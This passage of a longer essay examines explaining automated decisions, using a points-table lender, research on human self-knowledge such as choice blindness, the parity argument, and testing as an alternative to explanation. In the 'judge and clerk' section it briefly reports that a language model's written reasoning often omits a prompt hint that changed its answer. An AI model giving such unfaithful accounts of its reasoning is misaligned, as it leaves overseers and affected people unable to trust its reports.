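Much of what remains unexplained is due to the size of the networks, but some is due to the limits of current methods. The graphs of March 2025 could not explain attention, and those of July 2025 partly could, though both described the same kind of network. Even with better methods, people may not be able to follow the explanation. When Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers, they found many rules of thumb working in parallel. Some estimate the size of the sum, and others look up its last digit, for instance that 6 and 9 give a 5. Almost none represents the full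 answer until the last layers. If such a simple task involves that many parts, a complete and correct explanation of a medical diagnosis could be as unreadable as a linear model with 5,000 weights.

An explanation can often be far from complete and still be enough. A bank that uses a neural network can still offer counterfactuals that it has checked, and attributions with their method and reference point stated. An auditor can compare decisions on real applicants from different groups. If a language model made the decision, its written reasoning is worth reading. A mention of the applicant's postcode would be a good reason to investigate, but the lack of one would be weak evidence that the postcode played no part.

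## Why a simple model's decision still resists a full explanation

Even a model that anyone can follow leaves much about its decisions unexplained. Nothing in the imaginary lender's formula, 3a + 2b + 2c + 1d ≥ 4, is secret or complicated. Yet the applicant without a steady income or an old account, who asks "why was I refused?", may want to know any of these things:

- how the answers on the form led to the refusal
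- why the model has these weights and this threshold
- why people with such answers repay less often
- why it is right to decide on that basis

A "why" question often has several kinds of answer, as Miller (2017) points out in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of what philosophers and psychologists have learned about explanation. A pen contains ink because someone filled it, and also because pens are for writing, and neither answer makes the other unnecessary.

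### The choices behind the formula

The formula shows that the applicant scored 3, one point short of the threshold. To learn why the threshold is 4, the applicant would have to ask what the lender was trying to achieve. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, note that one lender may try to minimise defaults, another to maximise profit, and a third to find good borrowers whom others overlook.

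Suppose a quarter of past borrowers with 3 points defaulted, a repaid loan earns £2,000 and a default costs £8,000. A hundred such loans would earn 75 × £2,000 = £150,000 and lose 25 × £8,000 = £200,000, so a lender that wants a profit would refuse them. If it charged enough interest to earn £3,000 on each repaid loan, and this caused no extra defaults, the same loans would earn £225,000 and it would approve them. The applicant and the past borrowers are the same in both cases, but the decision changes because of the lender's pricing, which isn't in the formula.

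*Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini, 2018) describes a real choice of this kind. HART, a tool developed for the police in Durham, England, uses 509 decision trees to predict whether a person under arrest will commit a serious offence within two years. Senior officers helped decide that missing a future serious offender was worse than raising a false alarm, so the developers built the model to make about two overcautious errors for every dangerous one. Someone who read all 509 trees would still not learn who made that decision or why.

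The weights come from the records of past borrowers, so explaining them requires the training data. The lender would also have to explain how it treated unusual cases, why it chose a linear model, and why it collected these four features and not, for example, rent payments. Some of the relevant data may not exist. Scantamburlo and colleagues note that nobody can observe what jailed suspects would have done if released, and a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Even with a complete record, the weights might be partly arbitrary, because weights on correlated features are unstable and other models may predict just as well.

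Selbst and Barocas want developers to document such choices, the reasons for them, and the options they rejected. This documentation would explain why the model looks as it does, but not why its patterns hold.

### Easy to follow, hard to make sense of

Selbst and Barocas distinguish two problems that people often confuse. A model is *inscrutable* if its rules are too complex, numerous and interdependent for anyone to follow in practice. It is *nonintuitive* if people can follow the rules but cannot sensibly explain why they work. Making a model smaller helps only with inscrutability.

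One example is a study which found that employees stayed longer in their jobs if they had installed a web browser other than the one that came with their computer. An employer could turn this into a rule with a single yes-or-no question. An executive at the company involved suggested that such people make informed choices, but this was a guess, and the pattern could have been a coincidence.

One early credit-scoring system gave applicants 39 points if they had lived at their address for less than six months, 30 if they had lived there for between six months and about a year and a half, and 27 for the next two years. They could not reach 39 again until they had stayed for seven and a half years. The whole system was complicated, but this part is easy to apply. It is much harder to see why someone who moved last month should be a better risk than someone who moved two years ago.

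When a model doesn't show why a pattern holds, people readily supply a reason. Researchers used LIME to examine a network that distinguished wolves from huskies and found that it relied on snow in the background. This seems easy to explain, because wolves tend to live in snowy places. But when Selbst and Barocas recalled the finding while writing their article, they disagreed about which animal had been in the snow. They take this as a sign that the opposite result would have seemed just as natural.

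The lender's rule has the same gap as the browser rule, though it looks more sensible. Suppose borrowers with accounts older than five years do repay more often. Years of practice might have made them better at managing money, or banks might close the accounts of customers who get into trouble, so that mostly reliable people have old accounts. Either explanation is compatible with a weight of 2. Waiting would make the applicant a better borrower under the first explanation, but under the second it would improve the score without changing the applicant's habits. To find out which is right, someone would need evidence from outside the lender's table, such as what happened to the customers whose accounts the banks closed.

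A causal theory might not be intuitive either. Selbst and Barocas point out that careful experiments can reveal causes as strange as any correlation.

Car insurance provides a well-studied case. American insurers use scores based on people's credit histories to set premiums, and the FTC (2007), the US consumer protection agency, found that these scores effectively predict the claims people will file. In testimony about the study, the FTC said it was not clear why. The pattern takes one sentence to state: people with lower scores tend to cost insurers more. The Consumer Federation of America (2007), a consumer group, objected that insurers who need not show a meaningful connection could just as well set prices by hair colour. (It also disputed the finding itself, because the insurance industry had helped to choose the data.)

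### Whether the pattern is a good reason

Knowing why credit history predicts claims would not settle whether insurers should use it. The FTC also found that African-Americans and Hispanics, as groups, tend to have lower scores, so the practice probably makes them pay relatively more. But the scores predicted claims within each group and had only a small effect as a stand-in for race. The agency tried and failed to build a score that predicted risk well and narrowed the differences between groups. These findings support insurers if premiums should simply follow risk, but they are much less reassuring to someone who thinks people should pay more only because of how they drive, and more statistics would not resolve that disagreement.

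The computer scientist Ed Felten separates these complaints in a Princeton CITP blog post, *What does it mean to ask for an “explainable” algorithm?* (2017). He imagines a bank that considers the colour of people's socks because reliable studies show that it predicts default. The algorithm is easy to explain, but nobody understands why sock colour predicts default. In other cases, people understand the algorithm but think it is unjust. When they say it hasn't been explained, they mean that nobody has adequately justified it to them.

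The justification for a decision may have little to do with the model. Selbst and Barocas describe a lender that uses an ordinary prediction of default to find reliable borrowers in poorly served neighbourhoods, then charges them high interest because they have few alternatives. Another lender could use the same prediction to offer them fair terms. One can condemn the first lender without looking at either model.

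Some legal scholars would avoid the problem by allowing only features with an intuitive connection to the outcome. Pauline Kim, for example, thinks a model should be illegal if it disadvantages a protected group and nobody can give an intuitive explanation of why its features matter. Selbst and Barocas object that this could rule out improvements. They imagine a lender whose use of social media data makes no intuitive sense but, according to its records, has reduced the model's disadvantage to Black applicants. That is a good argument against banning every strange feature, but a refused applicant still could not tell what their social media posts had to do with repaying a loan.

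### Faults that are not specific to neural networks

These difficulties do not come from using a neural network. Lipton (2017), in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, complains that people blame the opacity of networks for faults that all supervised learning shares. Linear models also fail to separate essential correlations from accidental ones, do not necessarily reveal causes, and take no account of what people consider fair. Lipton accepts that a linear model is interpretable in the sense of being simple, but "decidedly not" in the sense of explaining what it depends on in the world. No method of interpretation could make any supervised model acceptable to an applicant who insisted that the decision-maker understand what a loan is.

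Scantamburlo and colleagues go further, writing that even a linear combination of features cannot give an "unvarnished explanation" to someone whom an algorithm has denied liberty. This is too strong if the person wants to know how the points added up, but right if they want to know why people with similar records reoffend.

A lender that replaces a neural network with a points table can explain how the inputs produced the output, but still owes the applicant the rest of the explanation. The replacement may help a little with the rest too. Selbst and Barocas observe that much of the value of machine learning lies in finding patterns that people would not think of, and a flexible model has more opportunity than a points table to rely on strange ones.

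### "Why me and not her?"

Even a simple model's arithmetic has no single complete summary because, according to Miller, people usually ask why one thing happened rather than another, often without stating the alternative. Philosophers call the event the *fact* and the alternative the *foil*. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) gives the example of Elmo, who drank the water because he was thirsty. His thirst explains why he drank water rather than nothing, but not why he drank water rather than tea.

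The refused applicant might ask "why me and not her?" about a neighbour who got a loan. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) quotes a principle for answering such questions, which comes from the philosopher Peter Lipton (not Zachary Lipton, the computer scientist whose papers are discussed earlier). The answer should cite a cause of one outcome that has no counterpart in the history of the other. If the neighbour has a steady income and a home but neither of the other two features, she scores 4, and the answer is her income. If she has only a clean payment record and an old account, she also scores 4, but the answer is the age of her account. "Your account is too new" would not answer the applicant's question in the first case, because the neighbour's account is just as new.

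The lender's rule approves nine of the sixteen possible applicants and refuses seven, so there are 63 comparisons of this kind. The formula is enough to explain all of them, but not every foil the applicant might raise. The applicant may ask why the lender didn't offer a smaller loan, which is not one of the rule's outputs. In a dialogue that Miller invents, a user asks why an arthropod classifier did not label an eight-legged animal an octopus, and learns that the program can only classify arthropods. The applicant may also ask why a competitor with different weights would have approved the loan. The answer depends on what each lender was trying to achieve and what data it had.

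An explanation of why the lender refused rather than not refusing would cover every foil, but as Miller reports, Peter Lipton showed that it amounts to a list of all the causes, which is seldom useful. Such a list can be unhelpful even for a small model. Selbst and Barocas recount an imaginary scoring system with eight features. Someone who falls one point short could find all eight listed as main reasons, because a better answer on any one of them would have been enough.

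Not everyone agrees that every "why" question has a foil. Miller cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who think people often ask about plain facts out of curiosity and want an unbroken chain of causes. If they are right, some questions have no comparison to narrow them, and a full answer is even harder to give.

### What a formula can settle

Defenders of simple models can reply that an explanation only has to be good enough for its purpose, not complete. According to Miller, people rarely expect to hear the whole cause of an event, and most adults can explain to a child why a bouncing ball stops without going back to the Big Bang. On this view, a formula that people can follow is good enough for several important purposes.

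The applicant can use the lender's rule to prove an error. If the account is really six years old and the file lists two, the correct score is 5 and the lender should have approved the loan. The applicant can also check for consistency, since an approval for someone with the same four answers would mean the lender had not followed its rule. Anyone can see that the rule does not use race, sex or religion. The features it does use could still discriminate by standing in for them, but the rule shows which features to investigate.

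Some of these checks are also possible with an opaque model. Felten notes that what-if questions can always be answered, such as how the result would have changed with another $1,000 of income. A bank can correct the age of an account and run its neural network again, and it can show from the list of inputs that race is not one of them. But the applicant has to rely on the bank to run the test, and each run covers only one case. A reader of Felten's post objected that knowing the results for an extra $500 and an extra $1,000 may not help predict the result for $501. With the lender's formula, the applicant can check alone. Every weight is positive, so having one more of the four features can never turn an approval into a refusal for any applicant. For a large network, a guarantee that covers every possible applicant can be very hard to compute.

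The formula also helps people argue about what it does not explain. Kim argues that people can debate whether the attributes driving a model's outputs are acceptable only if they can see which attributes those are. The doctors could dispute the link between asthma and a lower risk of death because they could see it in a readable model. Selbst and Barocas agree that people need to understand a model to judge it, but their example of the predatory lender suggests that people can sometimes judge a policy without reading the model behind it. To debate one feature, though, such as whether it is fair to require an account to be five years old, people first have to know that the feature counts and by how much.

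## Whether human decision-makers explain themselves any better

Someone refused a loan might prefer a loan officer to a formula, because an officer can answer questions in ordinary language. How much those answers explain depends on how well people know what led them to a decision. Psychologists have tested this since the 1970s, and some philosophers have used the results to argue that the public demands too much explanation from machines.

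### The pair on the right

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it could have had an effect when asked about it directly.

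In another experiment, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him behave warmly and half coldly. Most of those who saw the cold version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms irritating, although these were essentially the same in both versions. They insisted that these traits had made them dislike him, but their dislike had made the traits irritating. A loan officer who dislikes an applicant could make the same mistake in good faith.

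Nisbett and Wilson think that people explain a choice by asking themselves what would plausibly lead to it, not by remembering how they made it. A fine weave, for example, is a more plausible reason for liking stockings than their place at the end of the table. If this is right, outsiders who know only the outline of the situation should give much the same explanation. Nisbett and Bellows tested this with a long application for a job at a crisis centre. They varied five facts, such as whether the applicant had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Readers rated the applicant and then said how each fact had affected their ratings. Outsiders who had not seen the application guessed what effect such facts would have.

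For ratings of intelligence, the readers' reports correlated at 0.94 with the real effects, and the outsiders' guesses at 0.98. The readers' correlations were much lower for ratings of the applicant's likeability (−0.31), sympathy (0.14) and flexibility (0.11), and the outsiders did about as badly. The readers' reports were accurate where common sense was, and having made the judgements themselves gave them no visible advantage.

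Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge several weaknesses in their experiments. They looked for situations in which people would be wrong, and the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. A person can also be influenced without knowing it and still give a true reason. In one experiment, students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", which made them more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of students who gave the expected answer rose from 10% to 20%. About half of those who gave it after the cues would therefore probably have given it anyway, and a student who said "My mother uses Tide" may have been right.

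*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that sceptics confuse the process of deciding with its causes. On this view, a shopper may know that she compared four pairs and settled on the last without knowing what made it seem better. That may be a good defence of introspection, but it is little help to a refused applicant, who wants to know what influenced the officer.

### Defending a choice one did not make

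The stocking experiment shows that position affected the group, but not which individual shoppers gave a wrong reason. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment that could identify such individuals. In it, 120 people saw 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials the experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the other photograph instead.

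Participants spotted the swap immediately in 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. The figure was at most 26% even when it included those who claimed afterwards to have noticed. Swaps between very different faces were no easier to spot. Most people explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected, and independent raters found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of choices that had not been swapped. Some mentioned features that only the rejected face had. Others fitted only the original choice, as when someone praised a smile while holding a photograph of a solemn woman. Not every explanation was therefore invented on the spot. Johansson and colleagues call the effect *choice blindness*.

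Patients with a "split brain" provide a more striking example. Their surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one of these patients a chicken's claw, which only the left half of the brain could see, and at the same time a snowy scene, which only the right half could see. The patient then chose matching pictures, pointing to a chicken with the right hand and to a shovel with the left. The shovel matched the snow, but the left half, which controlled speech, had not seen the snow. The patient explained that the claw goes with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

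The case proves that a person can sincerely give a fluent explanation without access to the real cause, but it cannot show how often people with intact brains do this.

### Noticing and keeping quiet

Other researchers have reproduced choice blindness, with varying rates of detection. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* reports that participants in Singapore, who did the task on a computer, noticed 16.9% of the swaps immediately. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, the immediate rate was 18.9% but rose to 60.9% when the researchers included swaps that people reported later. The difference suggests that some participants notice a swap and say nothing at the time.

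Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues tested this suspicion in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025). In their first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer, which showed them the wrong picture on eight of the 30 trials. Participants reported about 56% of these swaps. When the researchers then revealed the trick and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet, they identified 83% of the swaps they had not reported. Their pupils had widened at these swaps, as pupils tend to do when people are surprised. Some had thought they had pressed the wrong key, and others had assumed that the swaps were part of the experiment.

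A second experiment, with 23 people and black-and-white faces, gave weaker results. Participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they had let pass, though their pupils had widened at these too. Grassi and colleagues also caution that their findings may not fully apply to experiments with card tricks, where people cannot blame a computer for the swap.

Even so, the work seriously weakens the claim that people do not know what they chose. It does less to show that the reasons people give can be trusted. Ten participants in the first experiment never mentioned a swap, and eight of them said afterwards that they had given reasons for choosing the picture in front of them. If they had noticed the swaps, as they said, they were justifying choices they knew were not theirs.

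### When people know what moved them

The best evidence for self-knowledge comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Their participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, each described by nine attributes, such as the size of the home or the quality of its kitchen. Afterwards they reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the real weights by fitting models to the choices. Some models were linear, and others represented common shortcuts, such as looking at only one attribute.

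The average correlation between the weights a person reported giving to attributes and the weights estimated from their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. When the researchers asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, their average guess was only 0.44. Many participants had based their choices on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the correlations only slightly.

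Morris and colleagues also repeated Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders, and got a different result. They showed each outsider all of one participant's choices and paid for accurate guesses about the weights. The outsiders' correlations were lower than the participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. So the participants knew something about their choices that an observer could not work out from seeing them, although it may have been general knowledge about themselves rather than direct awareness of the process.

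The conditions were favourable, since participants had a table of all the attributes and instructions to pay attention to how they were choosing, and nobody had a motive to hide a prejudice. Participants were also worse at describing how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified their method, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

These results do not flatly contradict the older ones. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report what influenced them accurately when the real influences are noticeable and plausible, as size is for someone choosing a home. They also expected accuracy where a profession teaches its members which factors to weigh and gives them regular feedback, though they attributed this to knowledge of the rules, not introspection. Clinical psychologists and stockbrokers could partly report the weights they gave to different factors,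 and Nisbett and Wilson predicted that university admissions officers would be reasonably accurate too. They expected people to do badly with influences such as the order of the options, another person's tone of voice, or something that failed to happen.

A loan officer with written criteria can therefore probably say whether income or missed payments counted for more. The officer is much less likely to know whether the applicant's manner mattered, or whether the previous file made this one look worse. An applicant who suspects prejudice is asking about the kind of influence that people report least reliably.

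### The parity argument

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can fully observe the processes that lead a person to a decision, and the person is often mistaken about them.
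2. People nevertheless accept a decision when the decision-maker gives good reasons for it, without asking for an account of the decision-maker's brain.
3. A tool that supports or replaces human decisions should not have to meet a higher standard than the people it assists or replaces.
4. So an explanation of the same kind should be enough for the tool, and it need not describe the tool's inner workings.

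To support the first premise, Zerilli and colleagues quote a researcher who says that a well-dressed young person has a better chance of getting a loan from a human credit checker than an unshaven one. For the second, they point out that even after months of thought, people usually explain a major decision in a few sentences, naming the factor that mattered most and briefly defending its importance. Zerilli and colleagues think most official decisions have the same structure, though the stakes may be higher and some reasons are unacceptable. "I don't like Auckland" is a good enough reason for not moving there, but an official could not decide a case on such grounds.

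The explanations they have in mind refer to beliefs and aims. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls explaining behaviour this way the *intentional stance*. For a lending model, the closest equivalent might be a statement that the bank refused the loan mainly because of the missing income, while a list of the network's weights would be the equivalent of a brain scan.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces the argument to two premises: opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones, and if so, the concern that opaque AI should be more transparent is mistaken. The conclusion that this concern is mistaken is stronger than some of what Zerilli and colleagues write. They support a right to an explanation of automated decisions and join calls for greater transparency, but doubt that transparency about a system's internals is always useful.

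Their diagnosis of public opinion has some support. Emma Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, describes research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people object more to opaque algorithms than to human decision-makers because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. But a demand that arises from a mistaken belief may still be reasonable.

### A judge and a clerk

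Two hypothetical cases help to test the argument. In one, a judge refuses to release a defendant before trial and writes an opinion citing two missed court dates. In the other, a bank clerk applies the rule 3a + 2b + 2c + 1d ≥ 4 and tells an applicant that their score was 3.

When a judge cites a defendant's missed court dates as the reason for a decision, the missed dates may have decided the matter, or the judge may have disliked the defendant's manner and found the dates afterwards. Neither the defendant nor the judge can be sure which. A language model's written reasoning raises much the same doubt, because it often omits a hint in the prompt that changed the answer.

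The clerk's brain is as opaque as the judge's, but this hardly matters because the applicant can repeat the addition. If the clerk disliked the applicant and took off a point, the sum would be wrong. Hidden influences can affect the result only when the clerk fills in the form, for instance when deciding whether freelance work counts as steady income.

Some human decisions are more opaque than others, so anyone claiming parity has to specify which human the machine replaces. If a neural network replaces the judge, the defendant may lose no insight into the decision, but if it replaces the clerk, the applicant loses a complete account of how the answers on the form led to the refusal. To match the clerk, a model would have to be as easy to check as the points table.

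### Institutions and public reasons

In *AI, Explainability and Public Reason*, Jocelyn Maclure (2021) objects to the comparison with individual minds because institutions make officials give public reasons for their decisions and have procedures that correct for individuals' mental limits. In effect, Maclure denies that one person's opaque thinking makes human decision-making as a whole opaque.

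The reply works well for the judge. The defence can check whether the defendant missed two court dates, and an appeal court can decide whether that justified detention. Neither has to know what went on in the judge's head. The psychology also gives Maclure some support. Nisbett and Wilson expect people to describe their judgements accurately when they have training, explicit criteria and feedback, and institutions can provide all three.

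But appeal courts assess the written reasons. If a judge detains some defendants and releases others with the same record, and writes a respectable opinion each time, a court that reads one opinion at a time may never notice. Institutions can also apply similar checks to a machine. A bank could require an officer to review each refusal by its network, put the reasons in writing and answer for them. The clerk's points table already provides most of what these checks would add.

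*The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) adds that a duty to give reasons affects the decision itself. A judge who has to write an opinion is likely to think more slowly and carefully, and to avoid results that are hard to defend. Jurors give no reasons, but they have to deliberate with one another, which restrains them in a different way. Software that explains a network's output after the fact has no such effect on the output. The paper concludes that the explanation mainly gives the decision more authority, which is dangerous if the explanation can mislead people.

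This is a strong objection to the third premise, because it means the same words can do less good when they come from a machine. The objection applies less to the people who build the model, since a developer who knows that the bank must give every refused applicant a reason may leave out a feature that would be embarrassing to mention.

### Reasons that bind the next decision

Uwe Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI Lacks Regulative Reasons*, also denies that the two kinds of explanation are equivalent, because people's stated reasons come to regulate their later conduct and a model's do not. Once the judge has written that two missed court dates justify detention, lawyers can quote the opinion in the next case, and the judge will be under pressure to treat similar defendants alike. The stated reason can therefore guide the judge's later decisions even if it did not decide this one. If a program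 explains a network's refusal by citing a missing income, the explanation does not change how the network treats the next applicant.

Choice blindness offers a small test of this idea. After being asked to explain choices they had not actually made, the participants in Singapore came to prefer the faces they wrongly believed they had chosen. The change lasted for minutes, but not for days or weeks. This fits Peters's claim in the short term, but it suggests that stating a reason is not enough to bind anyone for long. A loan officer who gives a reason over the telephone may have forgotten it by the next morning, while a judge has a published opinion and colleagues who remember it.

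The clerk does not fit a simple contrast between people and machines. The clerk's reason, a score below 4, governs the next case too, but only because the clerk will use the same table again. A computer that applied the table would be just as consistent. Because this consistency comes from the rule, Peters's objection counts against explanations that someone adds to a network afterwards, and much less against a simple model that serves as its own explanation.

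### A higher standard for machines, or the same one

In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a double standard for transparency. They describe two kinds of situation in which a tool should be more transparent than a person.

A double standard might be reasonable for two reasons. Most people have some idea of how a judge goes wrong, because they have been tired, hurried or prejudiced themselves, but that experience doesn't help them anticipate the faults of a network like the chest x-ray reader that had picked up on the word "portable". A fault in a model that a bank uses for every application also affects every applicant, while one officer's bad habit affects only that officer's cases. Both support closer scrutiny of a large network, but neither gives much reason to demand more of the points table, whose possible mistakes anyone can look for. A double standard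 based on these reasons would therefore depend on how well people can anticipate a system's faults and how widely it is used, not simply on whether it is a machine.

*AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (Vaassen, 2022) defends a demand for transparency that can be made equally of humans and machines. People plan their lives around decisions about jobs, education and insurance, and they cannot plan effectively without knowing what affects those decisions. Vaassen therefore calls a system transparent to someone to the extent that the person can grasp what causes its outcomes. A rejected job applicant needs to know that better references would have helped, but not how the system or the hiring committee represented the references internally.

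This standard applies equally to people and machines and, like Zerilli and colleagues' view, doesn't normally require anyone to see the inner workings. But it is demanding, because the stated causes have to be the real ones. The clerk passes easily, at least on the score. The judge passes only if a defendant with a clean attendance record would have had a better chance of release. If the judge's dislike was the real cause, a future defendant who carefully attends every hearing will have been misled.

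### True reasons and plausible ones

The parity argument succeeds against one demand, the demand for a complete account of the mechanism behind a decision. Nobody expects the judge to describe the activity of neurons, and people would learn little from the description. Since human decisions are not ordinarily explained that way, it would be odd to require such an account of every machine.

Even so, a plausible explanation is not enough. The explanations in the experiments were all plausible, and according to Nisbett and Wilson that is why people gave them. People who accept a human decision-maker's reasons usually assume that they are true. If an employer says it rejected an applicant for poor references, and the applicant learns that nobody read them, the applicant is unlikely to be satisfied with the reply that human brains are opaque anyway. A bank would deserve the same complaint if it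 gave "insufficient income" as the reason for its network's refusals because that sounded sensible.

People also accept human reasons partly because those reasons are hard to check. Nisbett and Wilson could detect the effect of position only by studying many shoppers, and a judge cannot decide the same case again with no memory of the first time. A bank can test a stated reason by changing the input and rerunning its network, so a bank that never does this cannot use the limits of human self-knowledge as an excuse.

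## Whether evidence that a model works can take the place of explanation

Suppose a bank's neural network has predicted repayment accurately for years and makes mistakes about equally often for different groups of applicants. It isn't obvious what explanations of its decisions would add. In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) argues that words such as "interpretable" have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and disputes that machine learning has an important "black box problem". People who complain about black boxes often want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination. If they treat interpretability itself as the goal, they may overlook other means, so Krishnan would rather discuss the ends directly.

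The point about what interpretability is for does not depend on the point about what the word means. Lipton's notion of simulatability is fairly precise, but one can still ask what a person gains from being able to work through a model's calculation.

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, lists some of the problems opacity causes. It makes a model harder to trust and harder to check for accuracy and fairness, and it makes it harder for people to seek a remedy when the model goes against them. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues, starting from the role of reasons in law, add that a duty to give reasons restrains the decision-maker and shows respect for the person concerned. Setting aside trust, which presumably depends on the rest, explanation has five purposes here: catching errors, detecting discrimination, letting people contest a decision or adapt to it, restraining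 the decision-maker, and showing respect. An explanation may be necessary for one of these purposes and useless for another.

### Treatments that nobody can explain

The best argument for relying on tests comes from medicine. Vaassen cites the philosopher Alex John London, who pointed out in 2019 that common treatments often work by mechanisms that patients, doctors and researchers do not fully understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades, though its mechanism is still uncertain.

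Medical explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes the whole breast and much of the surrounding tissue, because a theory of breast cancer implied that this would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually refuted the theory. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, expecting the supplements to protect them. They stopped the trial early because more people were getting cancer and dying in this group than in the comparison group.

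An engineer can explain why a bridge will stand because the relevant theory is nearly complete. Medical theory is far from complete, so doctors who insisted on an explanation before accepting a treatment would often be choosing a plausible theory over a tested result. London draws the same conclusion for machine learning, arguing that hospitals should use a model only for the tasks on which tests have established its accuracy, and that choosing a less accurate model because it is simpler harms patients.

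*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) makes a similar argument about paracetamol. People trust it because of large trials and because they believe that drug regulators care about safety. The paper adds that understanding is not enough for trust either. It imagines a simple rule for allocating donated kidneys that is fair except that it reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Anyone who understood this rule would trust it less.

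The comparison with drugs is limited because most deployed models have never had a randomised trial. A drug trial randomly assigns patients to receive the treatment or not, and measures whether the treated patients do better. Developers usually test models on past records held back from training, which measures whether the predictions match the outcomes, not whether anyone is better off because a doctor or a bank used them. London accepts this and wants hospitals to compare models with current practice in trials before relying on them. The objection therefore applies much more to how organisations test models now than to London's proposal.

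A drug stays the same after its trial, whereas a bank may retrain its model every year, and its applicants change with the economy even if the model does not. A good test result from 2024 is therefore weaker evidence about the model in 2026 than a drug trial of the same age is about the drug.

### Errors that tests find and errors that they miss

Tests can reveal some faults without anyone looking inside the model, as with the network that had picked up on the word "portable" in chest x-rays. If hospitals mostly use portable machines for patients too ill to move, the word is a good sign of illness in a mixed collection of images, but it can't help distinguish the sick from the healthy when every image carries it. A hospital that tested the network on portable images alone would probably have seen its accuracy fall, though it would still have had to find out why.

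The drop in the risk of death at 332 in the intensive care records was harder to catch this way. The test records presumably contained the same filled-in values as the training records, so learning the pattern would have improved a model's score. Chang and colleagues found the problem by looking at the curve. A test at a hospital that handled missing values differently might also have exposed it, but only if someone had thought to run one. For the pneumonia model, the decisive test of the link between asthma and low risk would have required sending patients with asthma home and counting the deaths.

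Tests can catch many errors without an explanation, but they cover only the conditions that someone chose to test, and a person who reads a model may notice a fault that nobody was looking for. Being able to read the model is not enough, though, because people in the apartment experiments who saw the model's weights were often worse at correcting its mistakes. Explanations of black boxes can also be wrong, and *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning* argues that most methods for producing them ignore error rates and severe testing.

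Test results are also averages. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan, of whom 800 would repay and 200 would default. A network correctly refuses 160 of the 200 and wrongly refuses 60 of the 800. It is right about 900 people, or 90%. But 60 of the 220 people it refuses, or 27%, would have repaid, and none of them can learn from the accuracy figure that they are among the 60. An explanation helps those whose files contain a mistake, but not those whose files are correct and who resemble people who defaulted, because nobody can know whether they would have repaid.

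### Discrimination across many cases

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, imagine a racist judge who gives Black defendants longer sentences and cites their lack of remorse each time. The judge never holds a lack of remorse against white defendants, but someone would have to compare many cases to notice. Likewise, if a model's individual explanations all sound respectable, someone would have to compare many of its decisions to find any bias.

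Comparing outcomes is therefore necessary, and it does not require an explanation of the model. But it may not show what has gone wrong. Babic and colleagues describe a flu outbreak in which a hospital treats the sickest patients first, and Black patients are four times as likely as white patients to be refused treatment. The white patients may really be sicker, or the hospital's measure of sickness may miss more cases among Black patients, which would undermine the case for using it. The hospital can find out by checking how many seriously ill patients the measure missed in each group, which also requires data rather than an explanation of the model.

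An explanation has two advantages over statistics on outcomes. The first is that it can reveal a problem sooner. Babic and Cohen cite a statement by the American Society of Transplantation that the misuse of race as a variable in organ allocation had disproportionately disadvantaged Black patients. Anyone can see such a variable in a published formula before it affects any patient, whereas statistics on outcomes take time to accumulate. The second is that a single patient can read a formula but does not have everyone else's records.

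### The bait and switch

The case for explanation is strongest when people want to change their own results, but the explanation has to be true. Babic and Cohen argue that the usual methods don't provide true explanations. Like Rudin, they mean methods that use a simpler model to imitate a black box, as LIME does. Supporters of these methods promise the actual reasons for a decision, but people get a story that is consistent with it.

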